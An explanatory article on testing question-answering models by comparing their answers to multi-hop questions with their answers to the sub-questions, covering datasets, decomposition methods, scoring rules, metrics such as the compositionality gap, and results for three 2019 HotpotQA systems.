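# Testing question-answering models by splitting multi-hop questions into sub-questions

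## Multi-hop questions and how they are split into sub-questions

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on at least two facts, which the answerer has to find and combine. An example is "In what year did Guns N' Roses perform a promo for the film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective?" Most people would first ask which film that is (*End of Days*), and then in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for *End of Days* (1999). Each of these is a single-hop question, meaning that one fact answers it. The original is the composed question (or "the whole"), the two smaller questions are its sub-questions, and the ordered list of sub-questions is a decomposition.

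Benchmarks for question-answering systems usually score only the composed question, so "1999" counts as correct however the system arrived at it. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, gave a system all three questions along with the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. It answered "1999" to both the composed question and the second sub-question, but it answered the first sub-question with *True Lies*, a different Schwarzenegger film. Scoring the composed question alone would miss this failure to identify the film. Tang and colleagues suspect that the system matched the band's name in the question to the words around "1999" in the passage.

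The opposite pattern can also occur, where a model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the multi-hop question wrong. This looks like a different fault, since the model can supply each fact but fails to produce the answer that follows from them. How much either pattern proves depends on several assumptions, starting with those about the questions themselves.

### Bridge entities and question types

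In the example, *End of Days* is the bridge entity, which means that it is the answer to the first sub-question and the second sub-question is about it. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) explain the term in *HotpotQA* with a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. A reader has to identify Thom Yorke, whom the question doesn't name, before looking up his birth date. Questions of this form are called composition questions or bridge questions.

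Other types join their facts differently. The table gives one lightly reworded example of each, with its sub-questions from *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022).

| Type | Composed question | First sub-question | Second sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | On which continent do people speak Limonese Creole? | In which country do people speak it? (Costa Rica) | On which continent is Costa Rica? (North America) |
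| Conjunction | Which of Reggie Bush's 2011 teams had won Super Bowl XLIV? | Which teams was Bush on in 2011? (Miami Dolphins, New Orleans Saints) | Which of these two won Super Bowl XLIV? (New Orleans Saints) |
| Superlative | Which country on the Niger River has the smallest calling code? | Which countries does the Niger flow through? (Benin, Guinea, Mali, Niger, Nigeria) | Which of these five has the smallest calling code? (Mali) |
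| Comparison | Which of Hitler's parents died after 3 January 1903? | Who were Hitler's parents? (Alois and Klara) | Which of these two died after that date? (Klara) |

Only the composition question has a single bridge entity. In the other three rows, the answer to the first sub-question is a list of candidates, and the second sub-question narrows that list.

"Comparison" also commonly refers to questions that name both things to compare. "Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?" has no bridge entity, and its two look-ups can happen in either order. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, split it into two questions about birth dates, and a program then applies the operation "which is smaller" to the two answers. They also treat conjunctions in parallel, asking one sub-question per condition and taking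 the answer that satisfies both. Jiang and colleagues run the sub-questions of a conjunction in series, as in the table. The same type of question can therefore be split in different ways, and a model could do well on one version and badly on the other.

### HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions

Much of the early work comparing models' answers to multi-hop questions with their answers to the sub-questions uses two datasets. One of them, HotpotQA, has about 113,000 questions. To build it, Yang and colleagues paired Wikipedia articles, mostly by following hyperlinks from one article's opening paragraph to another article. They showed both opening paragraphs to crowd workers, who wrote a question that required both. In the standard "distractor" setting, a system receives those two paragraphs shuffled together with eight others that share vocabulary with the question.

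The designers worried about shortcuts, which let a model reach the right answer without a step the question was meant to require. For example, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from only one of the two bands' articles. They therefore added yes/no questions that need both articles, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. When they classified 100 evaluation questions by hand, 42% required a chain through a bridge entity, 27% compared two entities, and 15% asked for something that meets several conditions, but about 6% still needed only one of the two paragraphs.

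Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, built the 34,689 questions in ComplexWebQuestions from simpler ones. Each simple question came with a formal query for retrieving its answer from Freebase, a large database of facts. A program extended each query and used templates to turn the result into stiff English. Crowd workers then rephrased it, with a bonus for wording that differed greatly from the original. For example, a question about which films Robert Pattinson starred in gained an extra condition and became "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" About 45% of the questions are compositions and 45% are conjunctions, with superlatives and comparisons at 5% each. Talmor and Berant admit that this mix is semantically artificial, but the method shows exactly where the parts of each question were joined.

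### Fine-tuned models, prompted models and passages

The systems tested include transformers, which are neural networks that compute each word's representation partly from the words around it. Pretraining sets the network's weights using a huge body of text and an exercise such as restoring deliberately damaged passages. Fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of one task. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, took UnifiedQA, a pretrained transformer that its makers had already fine-tuned on a range of question-answering datasets, and trained it further on both the composed questions and the sub-questions of ComplexWebQuestions.

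To test a prompted language model, the tester gives it an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and does not change its weights. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.1, in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*. These models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions in general, but the testers did not train them on the benchmark. A model fine-tuned only on long composed questions may answer a short sub-question wrongly because it looks unfamiliar, but that explanation is less likely for a general-purpose model.

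Cutting across this is the matter of what the model may consult. In closed-book answering it gets the question and nothing else, so every fact has to come from its weights. Formally, the model gives each possible answer *a* a probability

P(*a* | *q*; θ),

where *q* is the question and θ stands for the weights. When the model also receives passages *c*, the probability becomes

P(*a* | *c*, *q*; θ).

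A wrong sub-answer in the closed-book case may mean that the model never stored the fact. When the passages contain the fact, a wrong answer means that the model failed to pick it out. With a search engine, a wrong answer could also result from fetching the wrong passages, so Jiang and colleagues chose the passages themselves. They gave the model two passages for each sub-question, one that contained the answer and one that did not. The composed question came with all four passages from its two sub-questions.

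### Exact match and F1

All of this needs a rule for marking answers right or wrong, and the usual rules are cruder than one might expect. Both standard scores go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of questions about single paragraphs. Exact match (EM) gives full credit if the text of the answer equals a reference answer and none otherwise, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. With precision *P* as the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and recall *R* as the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer,

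F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Tang and colleagues list some answers that fail exact match (EM). In one example, the reference is "from 1986 to 2013" and the model answers "1986 to 2013", so EM is zero. All three of the model's words are in the reference, so *P* = 1, and three of the reference's four words are in the answer, so *R* = 0.75. F1 is therefore about 0.86. Human answers on *SQuAD*'s test set also scored lower by exact match (77.0%) than by F1 (86.8%), mostly because of differences such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

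On an ordinary benchmark, this lowers scores by a few points. When answers to a whole question are compared with answers to its parts, it can produce a false finding, because a stray word in any one of the three answers makes agreement look like a mismatch. Tang and colleagues therefore added a "partial match" score, which accepts an answer if F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 when one of the two texts contains the other. They give "the company Mondelez International" for "Mondelez International, Inc." as an example of an answer that deserves credit, but it still fails under the rule as written, because its F1 is about 0.67 and neither text contains the other. Instead of matching words, Madhwal and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether two answers mean the same. They told it to overlook differences of units, aliases and abbreviations and to be strict about dates.

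### Where the sub-questions come from

People can write decompositions by hand, but that is slow, and researchers have found several ways to avoid most of the work.

Min and colleagues noticed that a multi-hop question often contains a sub-question that needs only light editing. Their system, DecompRC, finds where to cut the question. For a composition question, BERT, a pretrained transformer, scores every word as a possible cut point, and the system keeps the three points with the highest joint probability, which mark the start of a span, its end, and its main noun. In "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?", the span runs from "the player" to "MVP". DecompRC changes "the" to "which" to form the ungrammatical but understandable sub-question "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?" It replaces the span in the original question with a blank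 to form "Which team does ___ play for?"

The model that cuts questions into sub-questions needed only 400 labelled questions for training, 200 compositions and 200 conjunctions. Comparison questions needed no extra labels. On a sample of 50 composition questions, DecompRC scored 65.4 F1 with the sub-questions this model produced, 69.4 when the model was trained on 400 compositions instead of 200, and 70.8 with sub-questions that people had written freely. The sample is small, and the scores measure whether sub-questions help a system answer, not directly whether they are faithful to the original question.

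Some multi-hop questions can't be split into sub-questions by dividing their wording. "What country is the Selun located in?" looks like a single-hop question, but it takes two hops because one supplied paragraph places the mountain in the canton of St. Gallen and another places the canton in Switzerland. If one paragraph placed the Selun directly in Switzerland, the question would take only one hop.

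Splitting the questions in ComplexWebQuestions doesn't require a model, because they were built by a known, reversible procedure. To make a composition question, the program replaced an entity in a simple question with a description of that entity. Jiang and colleagues turn the description back into a question, which becomes the first sub-question, and use the original simple question as the second. For the other three question types, the simple question comes first, and the second sub-question is "Which one of the following" followed by the added condition and the list of candidates. This gave them sub-questions and reference answers for tens of thousands of questions without an annotator, though some of the results read oddly, such as "Return the country where Limonese Creole is spoken".

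*MuSiQue* (2021) builds multi-hop questions by combining single-hop ones, so the decomposition of each question is known from the start. Two question-answer pairs can combine if the answer to one is a named entity that the other question mentions.

**Learning without labelled decompositions.** Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, wanted to do without even the 400 labels. Their method, ONUS, begins with a pool of more than ten million simple questions, most of them from the web. For each composed question *q* it looks for the pair of simple questions *s*₁ and *s*₂ that maximises

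sim(*q*, *s*₁) + sim(*q*, *s*₂) − sim(*s*₁, *s*₂),

where sim is the similarity of two questions' word vectors. The first two terms favour questions close to the original, and the last one penalises a pair that asks the same thing twice. The retrieved pairs are poor decompositions, often about the wrong people or places, so ONUS does not learn to copy them. It trains a transformer to repair scrambled questions and scrambled decompositions, and to translate from one form to the other and back again, much as machine translation systems can learn from two languages without a parallel text.

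ONUS's sub-questions improved answers about as much as DecompRC's. A system that scored 77.0 F1 on HotpotQA without decomposition reached 80.1 with ONUS's sub-questions and 79.8 with DecompRC's. But some of ONUS's sub-questions were flawed. For a question about whether Coldplay and the singer Pierre Bouvier come from the same country, ONUS produced "Where are Coldplay and Coldplay from?" For a question about sales of one particular Roald Dahl story, it produced "How many copies of Roald Dahl's?", and the answer returned was the sales of all Dahl's books.

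For questions that came without labelled steps, Madhwal and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash write the decomposition as a short program, with a named slot for each answer. For example, "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" is split into finding the founding members, then the capital of each, then the northernmost capital. People then checked every decomposition, for 1,433 questions from six datasets.

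The sub-questions that current models write may need little correction. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a search system that breaks a question into requirements and checks a candidate answer against each. In a hand check of 30 questions per model, all 30 of GPT-5-mini's breakdowns and 29 of Gemini 3 Flash's were fully faithful to the original question. However, 30 out of 30 is still compatible with an error rate of nearly one in ten, and a list of requirements is easier to get right than a chain in which each question depends on the previous answer.

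### From a way of answering to a test

Nearly all of these methods began as ways to answer hard questions. Perez and colleagues trace the idea of splitting questions through IBM's Watson back to question-answering programs of the early 1970s, which translated a question into a small program made of sub-programs. Talmor and Berant built ComplexWebQuestions to show that decomposition helps systems answer complex questions. On its test set, their system's top answer was correct for 27.5% of questions with decomposition, up from 20.8% without it.

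Tang and colleagues used DecompRC to test question-answering systems rather than to raise their scores. They ran it on HotpotQA composition questions, used simple rules to find the bridge entity (usually the title of one paragraph that appears in the text of the other), and had people correct the results until they had 1,000 composed questions with reliable sub-questions and sub-answers. They then checked how well systems that did well on the composed questions could answer the sub-questions. For the strongest models, testing may now be the main use of decomposition. Madhwal and colleagues found that decomposition barely helped GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models to answer, and sometimes hurt, but that disagreement between a model's direct answer and its answer through sub-questions was still a useful warning of error.

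Sub-questions have to be better for testing a model than for helping a system answer. An answering system can work well even with bad sub-questions. The system built by Perez and colleagues still receives the original question and the passages at the final step, and it scored just as well (80.2 F1) when it was given the answers to the sub-questions without the sub-questions. In a test, a bad sub-question produces a mismatch that is not due to the model.

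What a test needs is an equivalence condition: correct answers to all the parts must fix the answer to the whole. For two hops, call the composed question *Q* and the first sub-question *q*₁, and let *q*₂(*x*) be the second sub-question with *x* in the blank. If *a*₁ is the correct answer to *q*₁, the condition is that

the correct answer to *q*₂(*a*₁) = the correct answer to *Q*.

Madhwal and colleagues had people check each decomposition for exactly this reason, so that a disagreement could not be the fault of the plan.

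The condition is fairly easy to miss, especially when a sub-question has more than one right answer. Min and colleagues came across a question about which animal races every year for a national title during a certain post-season college football game. Its first sub-question asks only for a post-season college football game. The supplied paragraphs mention several, and only one of them includes an animal race. If the model lists all the games and is asked the second sub-question about each, it gets the right animal. If it names only one of the other games, it has answered the first sub-question correctly, but the second sub-question is then about a game with no race. When a sub-question has several answers, a correct answer therefore has to include all of them. Some decompositions used in practice ignore this or break the condition in some other way.

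Tang and colleagues fill the blank in the second sub-question with the correct bridge entity, so it tests only the second fact, regardless of how the model answered the first sub-question. A tester can instead insert the model's own earlier answer, right or wrong, and follow the chain to its end. The model's final answer is then the chain answer, which the tester can compare with the direct answer, the one the model gives to the composed question.

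When the condition holds, someone who knows both facts has enough information to answer the full question, but someone who answers it correctly may have done so another way, without knowing both facts. We can conclude from a correct answer that a model knows both facts only if we also assume that no shortcut exists, and the system that answered 1999 while naming *True Lies* is a reason to doubt that assumption.

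## The eight possible outcomes and the rates computed from them

The system that answered "1999" while naming *True Lies* got the full question right, the first sub-question wrong and the second sub-question right. That is one of eight possible outcomes, because each of the three answers can be right or wrong. Tang and colleagues sorted their 1,000 questions into these eight groups.

| Whole | First part | Second part | What it suggests at first sight |
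|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | The model knows both facts and combined them |
| right | right | wrong | It found the bridge entity but got from there to the answer without the second fact |
| right | wrong | right | It took a shortcut past the bridge entity |
| right | wrong | wrong | It guessed, or had stored the answer to the whole |
| wrong | right | right | It knows both facts but didn't combine them |
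| wrong | right | wrong | It lacks the second fact |
| wrong | wrong | right | It lacks the first fact |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | It lacks both facts |

Some researchers name the groups after such readings. *We-Math* (Qiao, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of maths problems with diagrams, uses "Complete Mastery" for a right whole with every part right and "Rote Memorization" for a right whole with any part wrong. A wrong whole is classed as "Inadequate Generalization" if every part is right and as "Insufficient Knowledge" otherwise. These labels are easy to remember, but three marks are not enough evidence to justify them. A model that answers the whole question correctly but misreads an oddly worded sub-question is classed as "Rote Memorization" even if it has memorised nothing.

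### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose that two invented models, A and B, each answer 1,000 composed questions and all of their sub-questions, with these results:

| First part, second part | A: whole right | A: whole wrong | B: whole right | B: whole wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 90 | 60 | 210 | 90 |
| right, wrong | 20 | 180 | 5 | 45 |
| wrong, right | 100 | 150 | 30 | 70 |
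| wrong, wrong | 40 | 360 | 5 | 545 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 250 | 750 |

Models A and B both score 25% on the composed questions, 35% on the first sub-questions and 40% on the second, but their tables are very different. B usually gets both sub-questions right or both wrong, and when it gets the composed question right, it has nearly always got both sub-questions right too. A more often gets only one sub-question right, and 100 of its 250 correct answers to composed questions come from cases where it got only the second sub-question right.

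### The failure rate among correct wholes

Jiang and colleagues write *s* for the mark on the whole and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the marks on the two parts, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If *N*₁₀₁ is the number of questions with *s* = 1, *s*₁ = 0 and *s*₂ = 1, and so on for the other groups, the failure rate among correct wholes is

P(some part wrong | whole right) = (*N*₁₁₀ + *N*₁₀₁ + *N*₁₀₀) / (*N*₁₁₁ + *N*₁₁₀ + *N*₁₀₁ + *N*₁₀₀).

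This rate is 160/250 (64%) for A and 40/250 (16%) for B. Tang and colleagues named it the "model failure rate". Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) use the same denominator for their "unfaithfulness ratio" in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, but report separately the cases where only the first part is wrong, only the second, or both.

The rate depends heavily on how many wrong parts count as a failure. Because models' answers are unstable, Qiao and colleagues also offer a "loose" version for two-step problems, which allows one wrong part. Under that rule, only questions with both parts wrong count against A, and A's rate falls from 64% to 16% (40/250). But the loose rule also allows the *True Lies* answer, which is the kind of case Tang and colleagues wanted to catch.

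### The compositionality gap and its denominator

The compositionality gap starts from the parts instead. Among the questions whose parts are both right, it is the share whose whole is wrong:

P(whole wrong | both parts right) = *N*₀₁₁ / (*N*₁₁₁ + *N*₀₁₁).

A's gap is 60/150, or 40%, and B's is 90/300, or 30%. By this measure, A is worse at combining facts it has.

It is easy to confuse this with the same ratio conditioned the other way round, which divides by all the wrong wholes:

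P(both parts right | whole wrong) = *N*₀₁₁ / (*N*₀₁₁ + *N*₀₁₀ + *N*₀₀₁ + *N*₀₀₀).

This rate is 60/750 (8%) for A and 90/750 (12%) for B. The numerators haven't changed, but B now looks worse. So the statement that a model "often fails the whole despite knowing the parts" is ambiguous, and its two readings rank these models in opposite orders.

The two rates answer different questions. The gap tells us how often a model that has both facts still fails to reach the answer. The reversed rate tells us what share of the model's errors on composed questions happen despite right answers to both parts, which matters to someone deciding whether to work on its knowledge or on its ability to combine facts. Only 8% of A's errors are of this kind, because A is usually missing a fact. The rates are linked by

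gap / reversed rate = P(whole wrong) / P(both parts right),

which for A is 0.75/0.15 = 5. A strong model can have the opposite pattern. If a model gets both parts right on 900 questions and the whole wrong on 100 questions, 90 of which are among those 900, its gap is 10% and its reversed rate is 90%.

Published figures use both denominators, sometimes under similar names. Meng and colleagues tested models on questions whose two supporting documents could be in different languages. According to their abstract, in up to 18% of cases the models answer both sub-questions correctly but get the composed question wrong. Their definition divides by the number of composed questions answered wrongly, so the 18% is a reversed rate and shouldn't be compared with a compositionality gap from another paper.

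Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives another figure, 6% for A and 9% for B. The wording of Khandelwal and Pavlick's (2025) definition of the gap in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* suggests this share of all examples, but when they compare models they divide by the examples whose steps are all right. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a share of all problems for a stricter failure, which they call the "composition gap". A maths problem counts only if the model can solve each intermediate step alone in at least one of eight attempts but never solves the whole problem, even when given the list of steps with their correct answers. A share of all problems depends directly on which problems are in the test. Wang and colleagues kept only problems that one small model had failed as a whole after solving every tested step, and they warn that their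 shares describe this set.

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap in earlier work as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. That drop is a different quantity, because it ignores whether a model's two right sub-answers belong to the same composed question. A and B each average 37.5% on sub-questions and 25% on composed questions, a drop of 12.5 points, but their gaps are 40% and 30%. Yu and colleagues compute their own measure question by question, and they also require the model to answer correctly on each fact under several rewordings, so that one lucky sub-answer doesn't count as knowledge.

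Even with the same formula, a comparison between models can mislead. Model A's gap comes from 150 questions and model B's from 300, and B's extra questions may have sub-answers that are easier or harder to combine. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares models only on questions whose sub-questions all of the models answer correctly. It also drops questions that a model can answer with the key name removed, since the model may be guessing. The resulting test is smaller, and adding one weak model to the comparison can remove most of the questions.

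### Success on the whole for each pattern of parts

A fuller description gives the success rate on the whole for all four patterns of part results:

P(*s* = 1 | *s*₁*s*₂) = P(*s* = 1, *s*₁*s*₂) / [P(*s* = 1, *s*₁*s*₂) + P(*s* = 0, *s*₁*s*₂)].

In the table of counts, this means dividing each "whole right" figure by the sum of the "right" and "wrong" figures in its row.

| Parts that are right | A's success on the whole | B's success on the whole |
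|---|---|---|
| Both | 90/150 = 60% | 210/300 = 70% |
| First only | 20/200 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Second only | 100/250 = 40% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Neither | 40/400 = 10% | 5/550 = 1% |

The success rate on multi-hop questions whose sub-questions the model answers correctly is one minus the gap, and some researchers report this rate instead. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports it for questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", where the model has correctly named both the friend and the friend's birthday.

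Jiang and colleagues expect a robust model to score close to 100% when both parts are right and close to zero otherwise, but neither A nor B does. The gap shows only that they fall short when both parts are right, while the full set of rates also shows where they succeed without getting both parts right. A gets the whole question right four times as often when it answers only the second part correctly as when it answers only the first correctly, as one would expect if the wording of the composed question often leads directly to the final answer. The expectation of zero is a little too strict. If the first sub-question asks for a list and the model leaves out one item, its answer is wrong, but the list may still include the item needed for the whole question.

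In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) reverse the conditioning by comparing sub-question accuracy between composed questions that the model got right and ones that it got wrong. For A, the sub-answers are right 60% of the time (300 of 500) when the main answer is right and 30% of the time (450 of 1,500) when it is wrong. This comparison helps someone who sees the sub-answers decide whether to trust the main answer. But each rate pools both sub-questions, so it doesn't distinguish knowing only the first fact from knowing only the second.

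### Which bridge entity goes into the second sub-question

Before making any of these calculations, the tester has to decide how to fill the blank in the second sub-question. Tang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both insert the correct bridge entity when they mark the sub-questions.

A chain answer uses the model's own first answer, so the second sub-question may be about *True Lies* and have no true answer. Madhwal and colleagues send each step as a separate query, without the original question or the earlier steps, so the model cannot detect that the film is wrong.

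When the first sub-answer is right, the second sub-question is the same under both methods, so the group of questions with both parts right, the failure rate among correct wholes and the compositionality gap are also the same. The methods differ only when the first sub-answer is wrong. If the model's own answer were inserted, most of the 250 questions on which A got only the second part right would move to "neither", because an answer about the wrong entity is usually wrong. A's 40% success rate with only the second part right, the clearest hint of a shortcut in its results, would then no longer measure what A does when it knows only the second fact. The four success rates therefore require inserting the correct bridge entity, while consistency requires inserting the model's own answer.

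### Consistency of direct and chain answers

Consistency is the share of all questions on which the direct answer and the chain answer agree:

consistency = (number of questions where direct answer = chain answer) / (number of questions).

Madhwal and colleagues count agreement whether or not the answers are correct, so two identical mistakes raise consistency.

The eight groups don't determine A's consistency rate. When A's first sub-answer is right, its chain answer is its answer to the second sub-question. If each question has one right answer and A answers a repeated question the same way, its direct and chain answers must agree on the 90 questions with all three marks right. They must disagree on another 80, where exactly one of them is right (the 20 with only the second part wrong and the 60 with only the whole wrong). On the remaining 830, they may or may not match, either because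 both are wrong or because the chain went through a wrong bridge entity. A's consistency rate could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 92%.

So the tester has to run the chain and compare the answers themselves. Suppose that A gives these results:

| First sub-answer | Direct and chain answers agree | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| right | 150 | 200 |
| wrong | 170 | 480 |

A's consistency is then 320/1,000, or 32%. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) counts a case as consistent only if the model's answer to the replaced step is also correct, which would lower the rate to 150/1,000, or 15%. Its formal definition treats the 170 agreements after a wrong first answer as inconsistent. It also excludes the 480 questions where the first answer is wrong and the final answers differ, because the model may not have relied on that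 first answer when it answered the whole question. With those 480 excluded, the rate would be 150/520, or 29%.

Madhwal and colleagues also ask whether agreement suggests that the direct answer is correct. Their "Reliability Multiplier" is the number of correct direct answers that agree with the chain answer, divided by the number of correct direct answers that don't. Suppose that both answers are correct in 110 of A's 320 agreements. A has 250 correct direct answers, so the other 140 disagree with the chain answer, and the multiplier is 110/140, or about 0.8.

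Agreement is a good sign for A, even though the multiplier is below one. A's direct answer is correct in 34% of the cases where its answers agree (110/320) and in only 21% of those where they disagree (140/680). The multiplier is low because A's answers disagree so often that most of its correct direct answers fall among the disagreements. The two percentages are therefore the better guide to whether to trust a particular answer.

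## Right answer to the whole, wrong answer to a part

The *True Lies* answer comes from a test in which Tang and colleagues put their 1,000 questions to DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, three systems that were among the best on HotpotQA in 2019. Language models have long since overtaken all three, but the results still matter because they prompted the inference that a system that gets a sub-question wrong can't have reasoned its way to the right answer to the whole question. One could apply that inference to any system.

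All three systems were designed to work in steps. *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Xiao, Qu and colleagues, 2019) introduces DFGN, which uses BERT to pick out the relevant paragraphs, finds the names in them, and links names that share a sentence, names that recur in different places, and names that appear in a paragraph with that paragraph's title. DFGN starts from the names that matter to the question, passes information along the links, updates its representation of the question and repeats. Xiao and colleagues modelled this on human step-by-step reasoning and reported that it could produce interpretable chains. *Cognitive Graph for Multi-Hop Reading Comprehension at Scale* (2019) introduces CogQA, which also combines BERT with a network that operates on a graph, and claims "unprecedented entity-level explainability" for it. DecompRC splits each question in several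 ways, answers every version (including the unsplit question), and uses a scorer to choose among the results.

### Results for the three systems

DFGN and DecompRC did worse on the sub-questions than on the composed questions, though one would expect the sub-questions to be easier. By exact match, DFGN got 58.1% of the composed questions right, but only 54.6% of the first sub-questions and 49.3% of the second, even though the second sub-question names the bridge entity. DecompRC got 63.1% of the composed questions right, but 61.0% of the first sub-questions and 56.8% of the second. Only CogQA did better on the sub-questions (58.6% and 54.0%) than on the composed questions (53.2%).

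The next table gives the percentage of questions in each of the eight groups, by exact match and then by partial match.

| Whole | First part | Second part | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 23.0 / 36.3 | 31.3 / 47.4 | 26.7 / 40.9 |
| right | right | wrong | 9.7 / 11.9 | 7.2 / 8.5 | 5.8 / 6.1 |
| right | wrong | right | 17.9 / 16.4 | 19.1 / 17.2 | 17.8 / 16.5 |
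| right | wrong | wrong | 7.5 / 6.5 | 5.5 / 3.9 | 2.9 / 3.4 |
| wrong | right | right | 4.9 / 4.2 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 4.5 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 17.0 / 12.1 | 18.6 / 11.1 | 22.5 / 15.2 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 3.5 / 3.1 | 3.4 / 1.9 | 5.9 / 5.6 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16.5 / 9.5 | 11.9 / 6.0 | 14.8 / 7.8 |

By exact match, DFGN gets at least one sub-question wrong in 60.4% of the multi-hop questions it answers correctly, compared with 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for CogQA. Partial match lowers these rates to 48.9%, 38.4% and 38.9%, but the number of failures hardly changes. DFGN has 351 by exact match and 348 by partial match. Its rate falls because many more multi-hop questions count as right (711 instead of 581), and the number with both sub-questions also right grows by about as much.

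The same table also gives the success rate on the multi-hop question for each pattern of right and wrong answers to its sub-questions. Exact match is listed first and partial match second.

| Parts that are right | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 82% / 90% | 91% / 92% | 88% / 90% |
| First only | 36% / 50% | 28% / 43% | 20% / 29% |
| Second only | 84% / 84% | 85% / 90% | 75% / 75% |
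| Neither | 31% / 41% | 32% / 39% | 16% / 30% |

By exact match, DFGN did about as well on the composed question when it had missed the bridge entity (84%) as when it had both parts right (82%). The two groups contain only 214 and 279 questions, so having both parts right could still give a real advantage of about five points, and by partial match DFGN did do six points better with both right. CogQA did 13 points better by exact match when it had both parts right, so its success on the first hop was associated with success on the composed question. For all three systems, though, getting the second sub-question right matters far more than getting the first right.

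Scoring may explain some of that. The second sub-question shares its reference answer with the composed question, so a sensible answer can fail on both if it doesn't exactly match a reference such as "from 1986 to 2013". The pattern remains under partial-match scoring, though. DFGN's success rate drops from 90% to 84% when only the first part is wrong, and to 50% when only the second is.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to the same word matching that they suspected behind the *True Lies* answer. In the failures they examined, the wording of the second sub-question was often very similar to the wording around the answer in the passage, so a system that matches those words does not need the bridge entity to find the answer.

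### The argument from a wrong part to a missing step

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. A system that reasons through the hops finds the bridge entity on its way to the answer.
2. If it finds the bridge entity while answering the composed question, it can also name it when asked the first sub-question alone.
3. It answers the first sub-question wrongly.
4. So it did not reason through the hops when it answered the composed question.

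The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it applies to fewer questions than the headline failure rates suggest. Those rates include questions where the system named the bridge entity correctly and missed only the second sub-question. Among the multi-hop questions each system answered correctly, DFGN got the first sub-question wrong on 44%, DecompRC on 39% and CogQA on 39% by exact match, or 32%, 27% and 30% by partial match. The conclusion also concerns only what a system did on a particular question, and doesn't show that the system is unable to reason through two hops.

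The partial-match figures are better here because the bridge entity usually comes from a Wikipedia title, which can include a tag like "(film)". A sensible answer would omit the tag, so exact match would mark it wrong even if it named the right film.

### Whether a system can name what it has found

The assumption that a system can name the bridge entity when asked for it alone is much less secure. Unfamiliarity with short questions, which could affect a model fine-tuned on long ones, is a poor explanation for the three systems' failures. About a fifth of HotpotQA's default training set (18,089 of 90,564 questions) consists of questions that Yang and colleagues had set aside as mostly single-hop, although these may still be wordy because their writers were trying to write multi-hop questions. CogQA did better on sub-questions than on whole questions, yet it failed on a sub-question for half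 of the whole questions it answered correctly. The component of DecompRC that reads the passages never trained on multi-hop questions. Min and colleagues trained it on SQuAD and the easy part of HotpotQA, and deliberately corrupted some of the training questions so that it would cope with clumsy wording.

DecompRC raises a different problem for the argument. When it treats a question as a composition, it first finds the bridge entity, then inserts it into a second question. It can still answer the whole question correctly and the annotators' first sub-question incorrectly, because its scorer may rank the answer to the unsplit question higher, or because it worded its own first sub-question differently from the annotators. In the second case, it did go through the hops, so the argument is wrong to conclude that it didn't.

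Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) came close to testing the unfamiliarity explanation directly in *Prompt-based Conservation Learning for Multi-hop Question Answering*. They suspected that training on multi-hop questions makes a model forget how to answer single-hop ones. To prevent this, they trained a model on SQuAD, froze its text encoder, and added new components for multi-hop questions. The resulting system, PCL, answered 73.8% of Tang and colleagues' composed questions correctly by exact match. It got at least one sub-question wrong in 41% of those cases, compared with about 42% for HGN, an earlier graph-based system without this protection. If forgetting were the main cause, we would expect a bigger improvement, but PCL was only about two points better than HGN on the sub-questions, so the freezing may not have preserved much. PCL answered the whole question correctly 96% of the time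 when it got both sub-questions right, and 95% of the time when it got only the second right.

A system can still miss a short question for reasons other than unfamiliarity, and the eight groups allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. A system that has answered the composed question correctly should find the second sub-question easy, since the answer is the same and the bridge entity is given. Yet by partial match, DFGN missed the second sub-question for 26% of the composed questions it answered correctly, DecompRC for 16% and CogQA for 14%. These misses look more like sensitivity to wording than a result of word matching, because the words that lead to the answer are usually in the second sub-question too.

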